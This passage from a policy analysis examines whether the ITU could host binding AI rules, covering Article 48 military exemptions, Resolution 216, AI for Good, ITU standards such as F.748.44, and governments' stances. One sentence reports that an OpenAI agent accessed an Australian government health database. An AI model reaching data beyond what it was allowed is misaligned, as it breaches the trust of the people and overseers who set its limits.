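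This made the article attractive to governments with no military secrets to protect. ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 90th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2022) describes allegations that some governments invoked the article only after the Bureau began to check whether their satellites existed, and that others invoked it for frequencies their armed forces did not use. Kratos' *Article 48 of the ITU Constitution*, a trade report, adds that some claimed military use to end complaints about interference from what looked like commercial broadcasts. Neither source names the countries, so it is hard to tell how common this was.

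A dispute between Lithuania and Russia shows how Article 48 can affect another country's civilian services. In July 2019, Lithuania began seeking agreement for 11 assignments to mobile stations in a band that telephone companies now use for 5G. Russia objected that November, invoking the article for satellite ground stations without saying which ones or where they were. Lithuania then asked the Bureau to record its assignments on the condition that its stations would not interfere with the Russian ones and that it would not claim protection from them.

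The Board removed the condition in March 2023, more than three and a half years after Lithuania started. According to ITU's *Minutes of the 92nd Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2023), one member wanted to rule that Russia could not claim protection for ground stations it had never specifically recorded. The Board chose the safer reason that the Lithuanian signals stayed within the power limit at the Russian border. It never asked whether the Russian stations were military.

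Article 48 was only one cause of the delay. A Bureau official told the Board that if Lithuania had asked for help earlier, the Bureau would have found Russia's objections technically unjustified. Still, Russia restricted Lithuania's network for years with objections that gave no details.

### What Resolution 216 changed

Radio conferences had been discussing the problem since 2012, and in 2019 they passed it to the Plenipotentiary Conference. The Board asked that conference to confirm four points. Agerpres (2022), the Romanian news agency, reported that delegates in Bucharest adopted a resolution on possible abuses on 11 October 2022. The text, in ITU's *Resolution 216 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2023), gave the Board part of what it wanted:

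| What the Board asked for | What members adopted |
|---|---|
| Governments must use these assignments exclusively for military radio | They must use them for military radio, without the word "exclusively" |
| No invocation for assignments that military and non-military radio share | If non-military radio uses an assignment, all the ordinary rules apply to it |
| The Bureau and the Board can ask for clarification and then apply the ordinary rules | They can, but a government may withhold information that could harm its defence |
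| Protection from interference only for recorded assignments | The same principle, but only in the preamble |

European governments had wanted a stricter text. Their proposal, CEPT's *Invocation of Article 48 of the ITU Constitution* (2022), would have required states to use separate assignments for military and non-military radio, but the adopted text only invites them to consider doing so. The proposal would also have stopped governments from withdrawing an invocation, whereas the adopted text requires them to withdraw it when the military use ends. The adopted text also urged governments to review their earlier invocations and let them withdraw outdated ones by 20 November 2023 without necessarily giving further information.

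The Bureau now has to explain its doubts when it asks a government about a claim. If the government disagrees with the Bureau, the Board can decide that the ordinary rules apply. The government may then appeal to the next radio conference, and the decision has no effect until that conference rules. If the Board decided a case shortly after the 2027 conference, an appeal could suspend the decision until about 2031.

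Franzoso (2023), in *ITU Resolution 216 (2022) Art. 9 and the “Third Way”*, argues that a government that loses its appeal should also be responsible for the period while its appeal was pending. The argument depends on treating Resolution 216 as part of the Radio Regulations, with the force of a treaty. This seems wrong, since Plenipotentiary Resolutions direct the ITU's work, and the ITU publishes this one in a separate collection. Franzoso also accepts that nothing in the ITU's treaties makes the conference's ruling retroactive. A government could therefore probably delay the application of the ordinary rules for up to four years with little legal risk.

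The 2023 radio conference received the Resolution, but none of the decisions the Bureau later collected from the conference's minutes concerns Article 48. The Secretary-General was due to report in Doha on how the Resolution was working. Gibson's summary of the Doha agreements is too general to show whether members revised the Resolution. They do not seem to have amended the Constitution there, so Article 48 is probably unchanged.

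### Why an AI rule would need its own clause

Read literally, Article 48 would exempt an AI system only if it were part of a military radio installation. That would cover software that picks frequencies for an army's drones, but not a language model on a defence ministry's servers, even if soldiers used it over a radio link. If members adopted the sample obligation to notify and test but added no defence clause, it could therefore apply to military as well as commercial developers. The American and Chinese defence ministries would be very unlikely to accept that.

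Drafters could adapt the three clauses of Article 48 to keep at least some safety duties in place for military models. Governments would keep their freedom over these models, but would have to protect them against theft, so far as possible, and warn other countries if one got out of control. The ordinary rules would apply once a developer offered a military model to the public.

Two existing AI laws have defence exclusions without any such duties. The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that a company or government sells or uses *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. If a system also has a civilian purpose, the Act covers it, but not its military use. The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, which have their own chapter in the Act. A company that sells such a model to ordinary European customers presumably can't avoid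 its duties under the Act by also selling it to an army.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a broader exclusion. It excludes matters relating to national defence, with no test of exclusive use. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A government could more easily use this wording to keep a model with both civilian and military uses out of a treaty.

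### Three cases

The table applies each type of exclusion to the sample obligation:

| Case | No defence clause | Exclusively military use exempt | All defence matters exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry trains a model for its own use | No duty, because nobody else receives the model | No duty | No duty |
| A company sells one model to the public and to an army | Notify and test | Notify and test | Probably notify and test, but the government could object |
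| One data centre trains civilian and military models | Notify and test any model that the developer releases | Notify and test the civilian models | Unclear if the government treats the whole site as a defence matter |

An exemption makes no difference to the ministry's own model at first, because the sample obligation begins only when a developer makes a model available to others. It would matter if the ministry shared the model with an ally, and much more if the treaty also covered large training runs and internal use. Other governments might worry most about the exempt models, such as one trained to find weaknesses in foreign power grids.

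Many commercial models already have military customers. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If one military contract were enough for an exemption, all four companies could claim it for their main models. Requiring exclusive military use would prevent this. Resolution 216 contains a useful version of this test, under which a frequency assignment becomes subject to the ordinary rules when non-military radio uses it.

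The exclusive-use test still leaves a gap for special military versions. Suppose a company gives notice of a public model, then trains it further for an army and makes it much better at cyberattacks. Only the army receives the new version, so the company doesn't have to give notice of it. If the company later sold that version to banks, it would first have to give notice and test it.

A data centre shared by military and commercial users is mainly a problem for inspectors. If it had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the government reserved 20,000 of them for defence, the reserved chips could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 145 days. Inspectors who could see only the other 80,000 would not know whether the company had trained a commercial model on the reserved chips.

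Separate buildings with their own power and network connections would help, much as separate frequency assignments do for radio. They would cost more, since the company could not use idle military chips for its other customers. Inspectors would still have to trust the government about what happened in the military building.

Outsiders have better ways to check military claims about radio than about AI. Anyone with a suitable dish can receive a commercial television broadcast, and Kratos notes that ground radar can show whether a satellite is where its owner says it is.

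### Is an exemption worth the price?

Supporters of an exemption can point to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which has nearly universal membership, with 193 parties, and does not apply to military aircraft. Governments must still have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate military aircraft. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which excludes defence, is weaker evidence. The United States signed it, but a signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty, and China did not take part in the negotiations.

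However, a treaty can have broad membership without exempting the military. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and it allows international inspections of military sites. Governments accepted this because each wanted evidence that the others had given up the weapons. They might accept inspections of military AI for the same reason, but only if they worried more about other countries' models than about keeping their own secret.

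Opponents of an exemption argue that frontier rules would then cover very little, because the same model can write software for a shop or plan an attack. Whether they are right depends on what the rules are for. If governments mainly want to test models before the public can use them, an exemption for exclusively military use would do little harm. But if they want to limit how capable models become, it could defeat the purpose of the treaty. Each host state could move its most advanced training run into a defence programme and notify only its second-best models. Each would know that the other could do this, and so would have less reason to keep its own promise.

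For the sample obligation, a narrow exemption therefore seems worth accepting, since the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to join without one. It should cover only models used exclusively for military purposes, and a ruling that a model does not qualify should apply during any appeal. Host states could also declare how many models they had exempted each year, without describing them. Other governments would then at least see an increase, say from two to 20, and could ask for the reason.

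## Do the ITU's AI summits and standards create obligations?

The ITU's AI summits and standards do not seem to have created a legal duty for any government or AI developer. An ITU standard becomes compulsory only when a legislature, a large customer or another party with power over a company requires it. Legislatures have required ITU standards on other subjects, but apparently not one on AI.

### What AI for Good does, and who pays for it

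AI for Good began in 2017 as a summit in Geneva on using AI for development. According to ITU's *Sponsorship Opportunities*, early partners included the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions, and the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists.

The summit has grown a lot since then. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2024 brochure* puts in-person attendance in 2023 at 2,400. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries in July 2026. The second figure also covers the WSIS Forum, a UN event on digital development held the same week, so the summit itself grew less than the figures suggest.

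AI for Good also runs between summits. According to the ITU, by March 2026 its networking platform had over 55,000 members, and the programme offered webinars almost daily and competitions for start-ups and young robot builders. Some of the ITU's wider AI projects seem useful. One has mapped where people in 33 countries would miss a disaster alert because they have no mobile coverage, and another gives farming advice to smallholders in Lesotho. The ITU's *AI ambition to action* describes a programme, added in July 2026, to help developing countries with AI skills, infrastructure and policy. Through these projects, the ITU helps governments use AI but does not ask them to regulate it.

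Companies pay for part of this through sponsorship. The packages in ITU's *AI for Good sponsorship brochure 2023* cost between 5,000 and 200,000 Swiss francs, with a discount for ITU members on the larger ones. Sponsors get publicity in return, such as a white paper in a newsletter with about 70,000 subscribers. The ITU reported 1.57 million francs in sponsorship across the whole organization that year. For 2024, it reported 33.77 million francs in voluntary contributions and sponsorship for all its work, 58% of it from member states, but did not separate out AI for Good.

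Sponsorship does not give sponsors a vote on any ITU text, but it may affect which subjects the summit covers. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now, who complained that the 2026 summit "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means".

Pledges and letters of intent come closest to commitments. According to the ITU, signatories of the AI climate pledge it launched in November 2026 promise measurable actions in line with international standards. That month the ITU also signed a letter of intent on telecom AI with the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* (de Looper, 2026) reports that the letter is non-binding and came with no funding or timeline. A company might keep such promises to protect its reputation, but it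 could drop them without breaking an ITU treaty.

### A commission without the host states

The AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, are its co-chairs. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members, who divide up as follows:

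| Main affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies and investment funds | 27 |
| National governments | 8 |
| International organisations, including the ITU | 6 |
| A trade association and two non-profit groups | 3 |

The eight governments are those of Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. The governments of the two main host states, the United States and China, have no members. Twelve American companies and funds do, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI. The only Chinese company is ZTE, which makes telecom equipment.

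The AI for Good Global Commission can't make rules. Its *About the Commission* describes its work as convening leaders, examining questions and issuing "calls to action". Members meet once a year. In *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), Axios doubted that the group could agree on concrete goals when governments disagree so widely on regulation, and suggested it might do best at bringing AI to people without internet access.

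The ITU modelled the Commission on the Broadband Commission, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010. Stokel-Walker notes that after 15 years of that commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's people are still offline. This is a slightly harsh test, since roughly 70% were offline in 2010 and the Broadband Commission does not build networks itself. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would have happened without it, and the same will probably be true of the new Commission.

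During the summit, 37 organisations and 11 individuals objected to the Commission's membership. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they argued that governments and companies alone should not shape AI governance, and asked for independent seats for academics and civil society. They also asked how the Commission would relate to other UN work on AI. Sonia Livingstone, a London School of Economics professor who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working on the ground hear first from people harmed by AI.

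The ITU seems to have taken some notice. An earlier version of the AI for Good Global Commission page listed civil society among the groups the commission brought together. A later version omits civil society, which makes the description more accurate, and announces that new commissioners will join.

The objection is strong even though the Commission has no legal power. One of its three focus areas is the "appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI. Several companies that new rules would bind are therefore advising on how much intervention there should be, and almost no one on the Commission has the job of disagreeing with them.

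### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

The ITU has a more official role in two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who review the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

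The ITU, UNESCO and the office of the UN's technology envoy share the secretariat of the panel and the Dialogue. According to the ITU, its staff helped choose the panel's members and are working with UNESCO to coordinate the Dialogue. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose obligations. The General Assembly asked the panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and limited both bodies' work to non-military AI. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a text that governments adopt.

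This work still gives the ITU some relevant experience, because its staff now help run a process that covers AI far beyond telecommunications. But their authority to do so comes from the General Assembly, not the ITU Constitution. States that wanted the ITU to keep a register for a separate AI treaty could cite this arrangement as a precedent for borrowing ITU staff, though it is a weak precedent for letting ITU members write the treaty.

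### How a Recommendation is made

A Recommendation goes through four steps in one of the ITU's study groups. The dates below are for F.748.44, a standard for comparing AI models, from ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025):

1. **Proposal.** A member suggests a new piece of work, and the study group adds it to its programme. This one entered the programme on 19 June 2024.
2. **Drafting.** One or more editors write the text, and members send in changes.
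3. **Consent.** The study group agrees that the draft is ready. It did so on 24 January 2025.
4. **Last call.** Members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantial objection, the standard passes without another meeting. This one passed on 16 March 2025.

The whole process took about nine months, which is extremely fast beside the five years or so that a treaty amendment would need.

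Members used the ITU's "alternative" approval process here, which is meant for technical texts. If editors cannot settle the comments, the draft goes back to a study group meeting, where it can pass over the objection of one government but not two. Standards with policy or regulatory implications must go through the traditional process, in which the ITU consults all governments. At least 70% of those that reply must agree to put the draft up for approval, and no government at the meeting may oppose it.

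Members chose the quick route for F.748.44, treating it as a text without regulatory consequences. It would be hard to treat a standard requiring developers to report frontier models to a public body the same way. Compliance with such a standard would still be voluntary, but on the traditional route either the United States or China could block it alone.

### What do the ITU's 470 AI standards cover?

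In its March 2026 report, the ITU counted over 470 AI standards and related publications, either published or in development. This number is only a rough guide, because the ITU (2025) had used the same figure in November 2025 for standards alone, and both counts include drafts that members may never approve.

The report has no breakdown by subject, but its account of the study groups gives a fair idea:

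| Subject | Examples | Study groups |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom networks | Network management, signalling, call quality, AI in 5G and later networks | 2, 11, 12 and 13 |
| Multimedia and AI models | Image compression, robots, tests for foundation models | 21 |
| Security | Threats to AI agents, and ways to identify them | 17 |
| Environment and cities | AI's environmental impact, smart cities | 5 and 20 |
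| Radio and broadcasting | Spectrum monitoring, AI in programme-making | The radio sector's groups |

Study Group 21 alone has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. If the ITU's total for AI standards includes all of them, at most about 320 items cover everything else, so telecom networks probably account for well under two-thirds of that total.

Many of the other standards have little to do with telephones. The AI Standards Hub, a British database, lists ITU standards on detecting driver behaviour and on AI that writes code. Members seem relaxed about the ITU's mandate when a text is not binding. They would probably read the ITU's Constitution much more closely if someone proposed making the same standards compulsory.

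Very few of these standards evaluate general-purpose models. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes about half a dozen, on subjects such as image recognition, forecasting and how quickly a language model responds. Neither ITU account describes a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. So very few of the standards, and quite possibly none, concern the safety of frontier models in the sense relevant to the sample obligation to notify and test.

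### What F.748.44 asks of a tester

F.748.44 is the ITU standard most like the testing half of the sample obligation. It applies to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. These include every frontier model and many weaker ones.

The standard divides a benchmark into the abilities to be tested, the test questions, the method and the software tool. Its table of contents, published in ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models*, lists requirements under six headings: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. The questions can be multiple-choice or open-ended and can vary in difficulty. The tester marks the answers automatically or has people mark them.

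To test a model's knowledge of medicine, for instance, a tester might collect easy and hard exam questions, run the model on all of them and report the share it got right. These requirements apply only to a tester who wants to claim compliance.

None of the benchmark's headings covers dangerous capabilities. Reliability and robustness overlap with safety, because a model that invents facts can hurt people, but a benchmark of this kind treats more ability as better. If a model learned more about making viruses spread, its knowledge score would go up, while a safety examiner would see a reason to delay its release. The headings also don't cover who must run the tests, who receives the results or what happens if the results are bad.

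According to the ITU's own summary, the standard is meant to help companies improve their models and customers choose between them, so these gaps are not really failures. A later standard, F.748.77, which members approved in December 2025, sets out the general steps for assessing a foundation model. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes it as covering security as well as performance and reliability. That is a little closer to safety, though protecting a model from attack is different from finding out what attacks it could carry out.

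The ITU's page on F.748.44 names four editors (Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu) but not their employers, and leaves the supporting members field blank. Stokel-Walker reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, now leads an international initiative to turn the standard into a working test system. Backers launched the initiative at the July 2026 summit and described the planned system as global public infrastructure for evaluating AI.

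A shared testing system could save money, because laboratories in several countries could use the same questions and accept each other's results. It would also give China considerable influence over what the tests measure. But no developer has to submit a model, and the initiative does not make a performance benchmark a safety test.

### Chinese and American participation

China puts more effort into ITU standards than the United States. Nikkei Asia reported in 2020 that China had sent the ITU 830 technical documents on wired communications in the previous year, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. These figures are old and not about AI, and document counts measure effort better than influence.

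The ITU announced two new focus groups around the July 2026 summit, one on AI in robots and other machines and one on AI agents. Stokel-Walker found that the first has Chinese leaders and will meet next in Hangzhou. Huawei and China Mobile back the second, but so do the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments. A focus group does early research, and a study group must take up the results before they can become a standard.

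China also plans its standards work centrally. The *National New Generation AI Standards System Construction Guide*, a 2020 government document available in translation from ETO AGORA, calls for stronger top-level design and more international cooperation on AI standards. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security study group, said of the Chinese at the summit that "they have planned it", and complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

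Taddei works for Broadcom, an American company, so American business has not abandoned the ITU. The United States and China both had national pavilions at the 2026 summit, according to ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026). Although the American presence at the ITU is small, the American standards institute, ANSI, runs the secretariat of the main AI committee of ISO and IEC, two other international standards bodies.

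China, too, is working outside the ITU as well as within it. In 2026 a group that included Huawei and Baidu released an international version of its own benchmark suite, QiuSuo, for language models, agents and robots. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the suite is aimed at mutual recognition of test results between countries, which is also roughly the goal of the ITU initiative. Chinese companies could promote whichever of the two gains more users.

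### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

An ITU standard can gain legal force through national law, as one did in American television. In 2010 Congress passed the CALM Act to stop advertisements from being much louder than the programmes around them. It required the Federal Communications Commission to make an industry document, A/85, compulsory for broadcasters and for cable and satellite companies. A/85 measures loudness with a method from an ITU Recommendation, BS.1770. Since December 2012, a station that ignored this method could therefore be breaking federal law, although the ITU itself had imposed no obligation.

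Congress also covered future versions of A/85, so engineers can improve the measurement without waiting for a new law. A legislature could treat AI tests the same way. But legislators would give up some control, in the ITU's case to a body where foreign governments and companies help write the text.

A customer can require a standard in a procurement contract. If a health ministry bought chatbots only from developers that had published F.748.44 results, companies that wanted its business would run the test, but others could choose not to bid. A very large customer, such as the US government, might change what the whole industry does, but a small country probably couldn't. Such contracts also wouldn't cover a model that a developer keeps for itself.

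The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002, Peru used this rule to win a case against the European Union, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. A voluntary international food standard allowed other species to be sold under the name with a qualifier, such as "Peruvian sardines", and the EU had to change its law.

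Suppose Brazil required its own tests for language models in imported robots. China might argue that Brazil should have based those tests on F.748.44. Brazil could answer, with good reason, that a performance benchmark is an ineffective way to find dangerous capabilities.

The trade rule is also narrow. It applies to goods, so it would cover a robot but probably not a chatbot that customers use online. It does not apply to government purchasing. It limits how countries regulate but does not require them to regulate, so a host state with no testing law would not be in breach. Enforcement is weak too, because a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeal body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

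### Has any AI standard become law?

At least one AI standard is binding, but it is Chinese rather than international. Since September 2025, GB 45438-2025 has set out how companies in China must label text, images and other content made by AI. A government regulation imposes the duty to label, and the standard supplies the details.

The European Union has a similar but softer arrangement. Under its AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, but it may also show compliance in another way. An ITU text would get this status only if the European standards bodies adopted it as their own, at the Commission's request.

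California's SB 53 comes closest to making an ITU standard relevant to frontier models. It requires large developers to publish how they approach incorporating national and international standards into their safety plans. A developer could comply by explaining that it had looked at F.748.44 and found it unhelpful for catastrophic risk. If the ITU wrote a good test for dangerous capabilities, ignoring it would still be legal, though more embarrassing.

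### Are standards where AI rules will be made?

At the 2026 summit, Bilel Jamoussi, the deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, called standards the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Stokel-Walker concludes that China, unlike others, has understood that governance happens in standards bodies when treaties are impossible.

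The claim is partly right. Laws often use broad words such as "adequate testing", and whoever writes the test decides much of what those words mean in practice. Engineers can also finish a standard in months, while governments take years to negotiate a treaty. A company that wants to sell in many countries has a reason to prefer one common standard to many national ones.

But so far, legal duties have mostly come before technical standards. Legislators and governments in the European Union, California and China made the main rules that bind frontier developers, then looked for technical details. Standards can settle how to test a model, but the main disagreement over frontier AI is whether a government should be able to require a test at all. A study group that works by agreement among companies and officials is poorly suited to overruling a developer.

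A major legislature citing an ITU test for general-purpose models would be good evidence for the claim, as would leading American developers voluntarily publishing F.748.44 scores. Neither seems to have happened, though the standard is less than two years old.

The new work on AI agents may have better prospects than the benchmarks. The focus group aims to keep agents identifiable and under human control, according to *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026). Onoe, who directs the ITU's standardization bureau, argues in *AI for Good 2026* (2026) that agents will need global standards because they work across platforms and borders.

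The ITU has helped to solve an identity problem before. Its X.509 standard defines the certificates that let a web browser check which site it has reached. No treaty requires a site to have a certificate, but browsers warn users away from sites without a valid one, so almost every serious business has one. If banks and shops turned away AI agents that lacked a recognised certificate, developers would have a commercial reason to get one. The certificate would show who was responsible for an agent, but not whether anyone had tested the model behind it. Banks could also demand proof of testing, but they would be more likely to ask for tests related to fraud than to biological weapons.

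## Which governments want AI rules made at the ITU, and which do not?

No government seems to have publicly asked the ITU to make binding rules for frontier models. Many developing countries want help using AI and a say in AI rules, while China and Russia want the UN to be the main forum. European governments support UN talks but have shown little interest in a wider ITU treaty. The United States rejects global governance of AI, though it has stayed in the ITU.

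### Who belongs to which AI forum?

In 2024 a UN advisory body compared seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of the seven. Only the G7 countries took part in all of them.

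The UN does not seem to have repeated the count, but participation has widened somewhat. About 60 governments endorsed the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A year later, India's technology minister hoped that more than 80 would endorse the one from New Delhi, according to Common Dreams (2026). All 193 UN member states can now attend the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so none would be left out if the count included it. Including it would be generous, because the Dialogue doesn't adopt rules. But the original count had a similar weakness, since most of the seven initiatives were statements of principle that gave their members no control over frontier models.

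Membership of the main forums looks like this:

| Forum | Members | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 states | Yes | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 9 states and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Yes | No |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Yes | Yes |
| OECD | 38 states | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe | 46 states | No, but it signed the AI convention | No |
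| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Yes | Yes |
| ITU | 194 states | Yes | Yes |

For frontier AI, the last two columns matter more than the second. The existing clubs of rich countries have the right expertise, but one of the two main host states is not a member. Both states belong to the ITU, the General Assembly and the much smaller G20.

The better argument for universal membership is that AI can harm people in countries that have no frontier developers. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can at least raise the matter with American officials through the safety institute network, but most countries don't belong to it. A country like Zambia could raise a similar incident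 at the UN or the ITU, or directly with Washington, where it would have little leverage.

### A vote, some help, or the ITU?

At the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that more delegations mentioned AI than climate change or human rights. The speeches show wide interest in AI governance, but "governance" can mean at least three different things to a developing country.

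Some governments want a vote, or at least a real say, on AI rules. In November 2026, Cuba told a General Assembly committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules for AI as well as creating and using it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The BRICS countries, meeting in Brazil in July 2025, called for global AI governance with the UN at its centre. Neither Cuba nor the BRICS countries asked in these statements for the ITU to write the rules.

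Other governments mainly want help with skills, money and computing power, which a treaty duty to test frontier models would not directly provide. At the Paris summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance also meant access for the Global South, where computing power, talent and data were scarcest. African governments at a summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The Group of 77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, put access to technology at the centre of its 2023 summit in Havana.

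The two wishes overlap, because a vote is worth much less to a government that can't afford to send anyone. Zambia abstained in the November committee meeting because developing countries had no secured funding to take part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. It was objecting to the terms of participation rather than to rules for AI.

Support for making AI rules at the ITU in particular is even narrower. African states, the Arab States, China, India and Viet Nam sent proposals on AI to the Doha conference, but these concerned the ITU's own work. The ex-Soviet regional group wants a new treaty conference, mainly to revise the ITRs. The African group's decision to make AI a priority in Doha is the best evidence that a large bloc values the ITU as a place to work on AI, but it doesn't show that the bloc wants treaty rules for AI models made there.

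A developing country might still have good reasons to prefer the ITU to the General Assembly:

- The ITU already has treaties that it can revise, whereas most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations to governments.
- Telecom ministries know the ITU well, and its development staff can help them with equipment and training.
- ITU conferences usually meet in Geneva or in a country that offers to host. The United States controls entry to the General Assembly in New York, and Xinhua reports that American visa restrictions kept the Palestinian president away in 2026 for a second year.

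The first advantage is limited because the General Assembly can also start treaty negotiations, as it did on cybercrime in 2019, when a Russian proposal passed by 79 votes to 60. Governments adopted the resulting convention in 2024. The General Assembly is also not restricted to telecommunications. The telecom ministry that represents a country at the ITU often has no authority over national security or AI policy, so it might have to refer every difficult question to its capital.

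### What the United States rejects

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

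The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach, even though it only reviews evidence, and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She also objected to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and to a "non-transparent" selection process. The ITU had helped run that process, reviewing more than 2,600 candidates with UNESCO and the UN's technology office, so the American complaint was partly about work that ITU staff had done.

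Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said more bluntly at the New Delhi summit a week later that "we totally reject global governance of AI". In September he told the UN Security Council that international dialogue must not drift toward it, according to the Center on International Cooperation. President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's. The United States had made much the same argument in late 2025, when it voted against a resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. It warned of a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

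The US government wants international cooperation on AI, but with countries it chooses and mostly on subjects other than rules. In June 2026 it hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, its partnership on technology supply chains. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a declaration there urging governments to treat AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. A separate US deal with China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as narrow, fits this pattern less well. It suggests that the administration will accept some commitments on AI if it negotiates them directly.

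This policy could change with the president. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and that July it supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. US hostility to any UN role is therefore recent, but because neither resolution was binding, an earlier administration might still have rejected compulsory tests under an international treaty.

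The ITU was not among the 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the UN system, that President Trump ordered the US government to leave in January 2026. The Associated Press reported that American officials wanted to expand their influence in UN standard-setting bodies where they compete with China, such as the ITU. The United States also depends on the ITU to protect its satellites and military radio, and the Secretary-General is an American whom it supported for re-election.

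If anything, these reasons for staying make an AI role for the ITU less likely. The United States stayed partly to limit Chinese influence over standards and to keep the radio rules working, and in Doha it proposed to bar the ITU from work on AI governance. If the ITU began to regulate American models, the United States would have a reason to reconsider its membership. Other governments would have to weigh that risk because they also need American cooperation on radio.

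### Europe wants talks, but probably not an ITU treaty

European governments have been much more willing to discuss frontier AI at the UN. In September 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. That week, a group of governments, including the Netherlands, called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful systems. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) counts 21 governments, while BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) counts 20. Neither of the two main host states joined.

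Governments that support UN talks on AI may still oppose a particular UN text. The European Union opposed Russia's November 2026 draft on AI governance. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called their objections mainly procedural. These governments may also have disliked the sponsor, but they did not say that the UN should stay out of AI.

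European governments do not seem to have taken a public position on an ITU treaty for AI models, but their actions elsewhere suggest they would oppose one or at best be indifferent. Most EU states declined to sign the 2012 International Telecommunication Regulations, and the European draft on AI for the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference was limited to telecommunications. European governments also have less need of an ITU treaty because they already have the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

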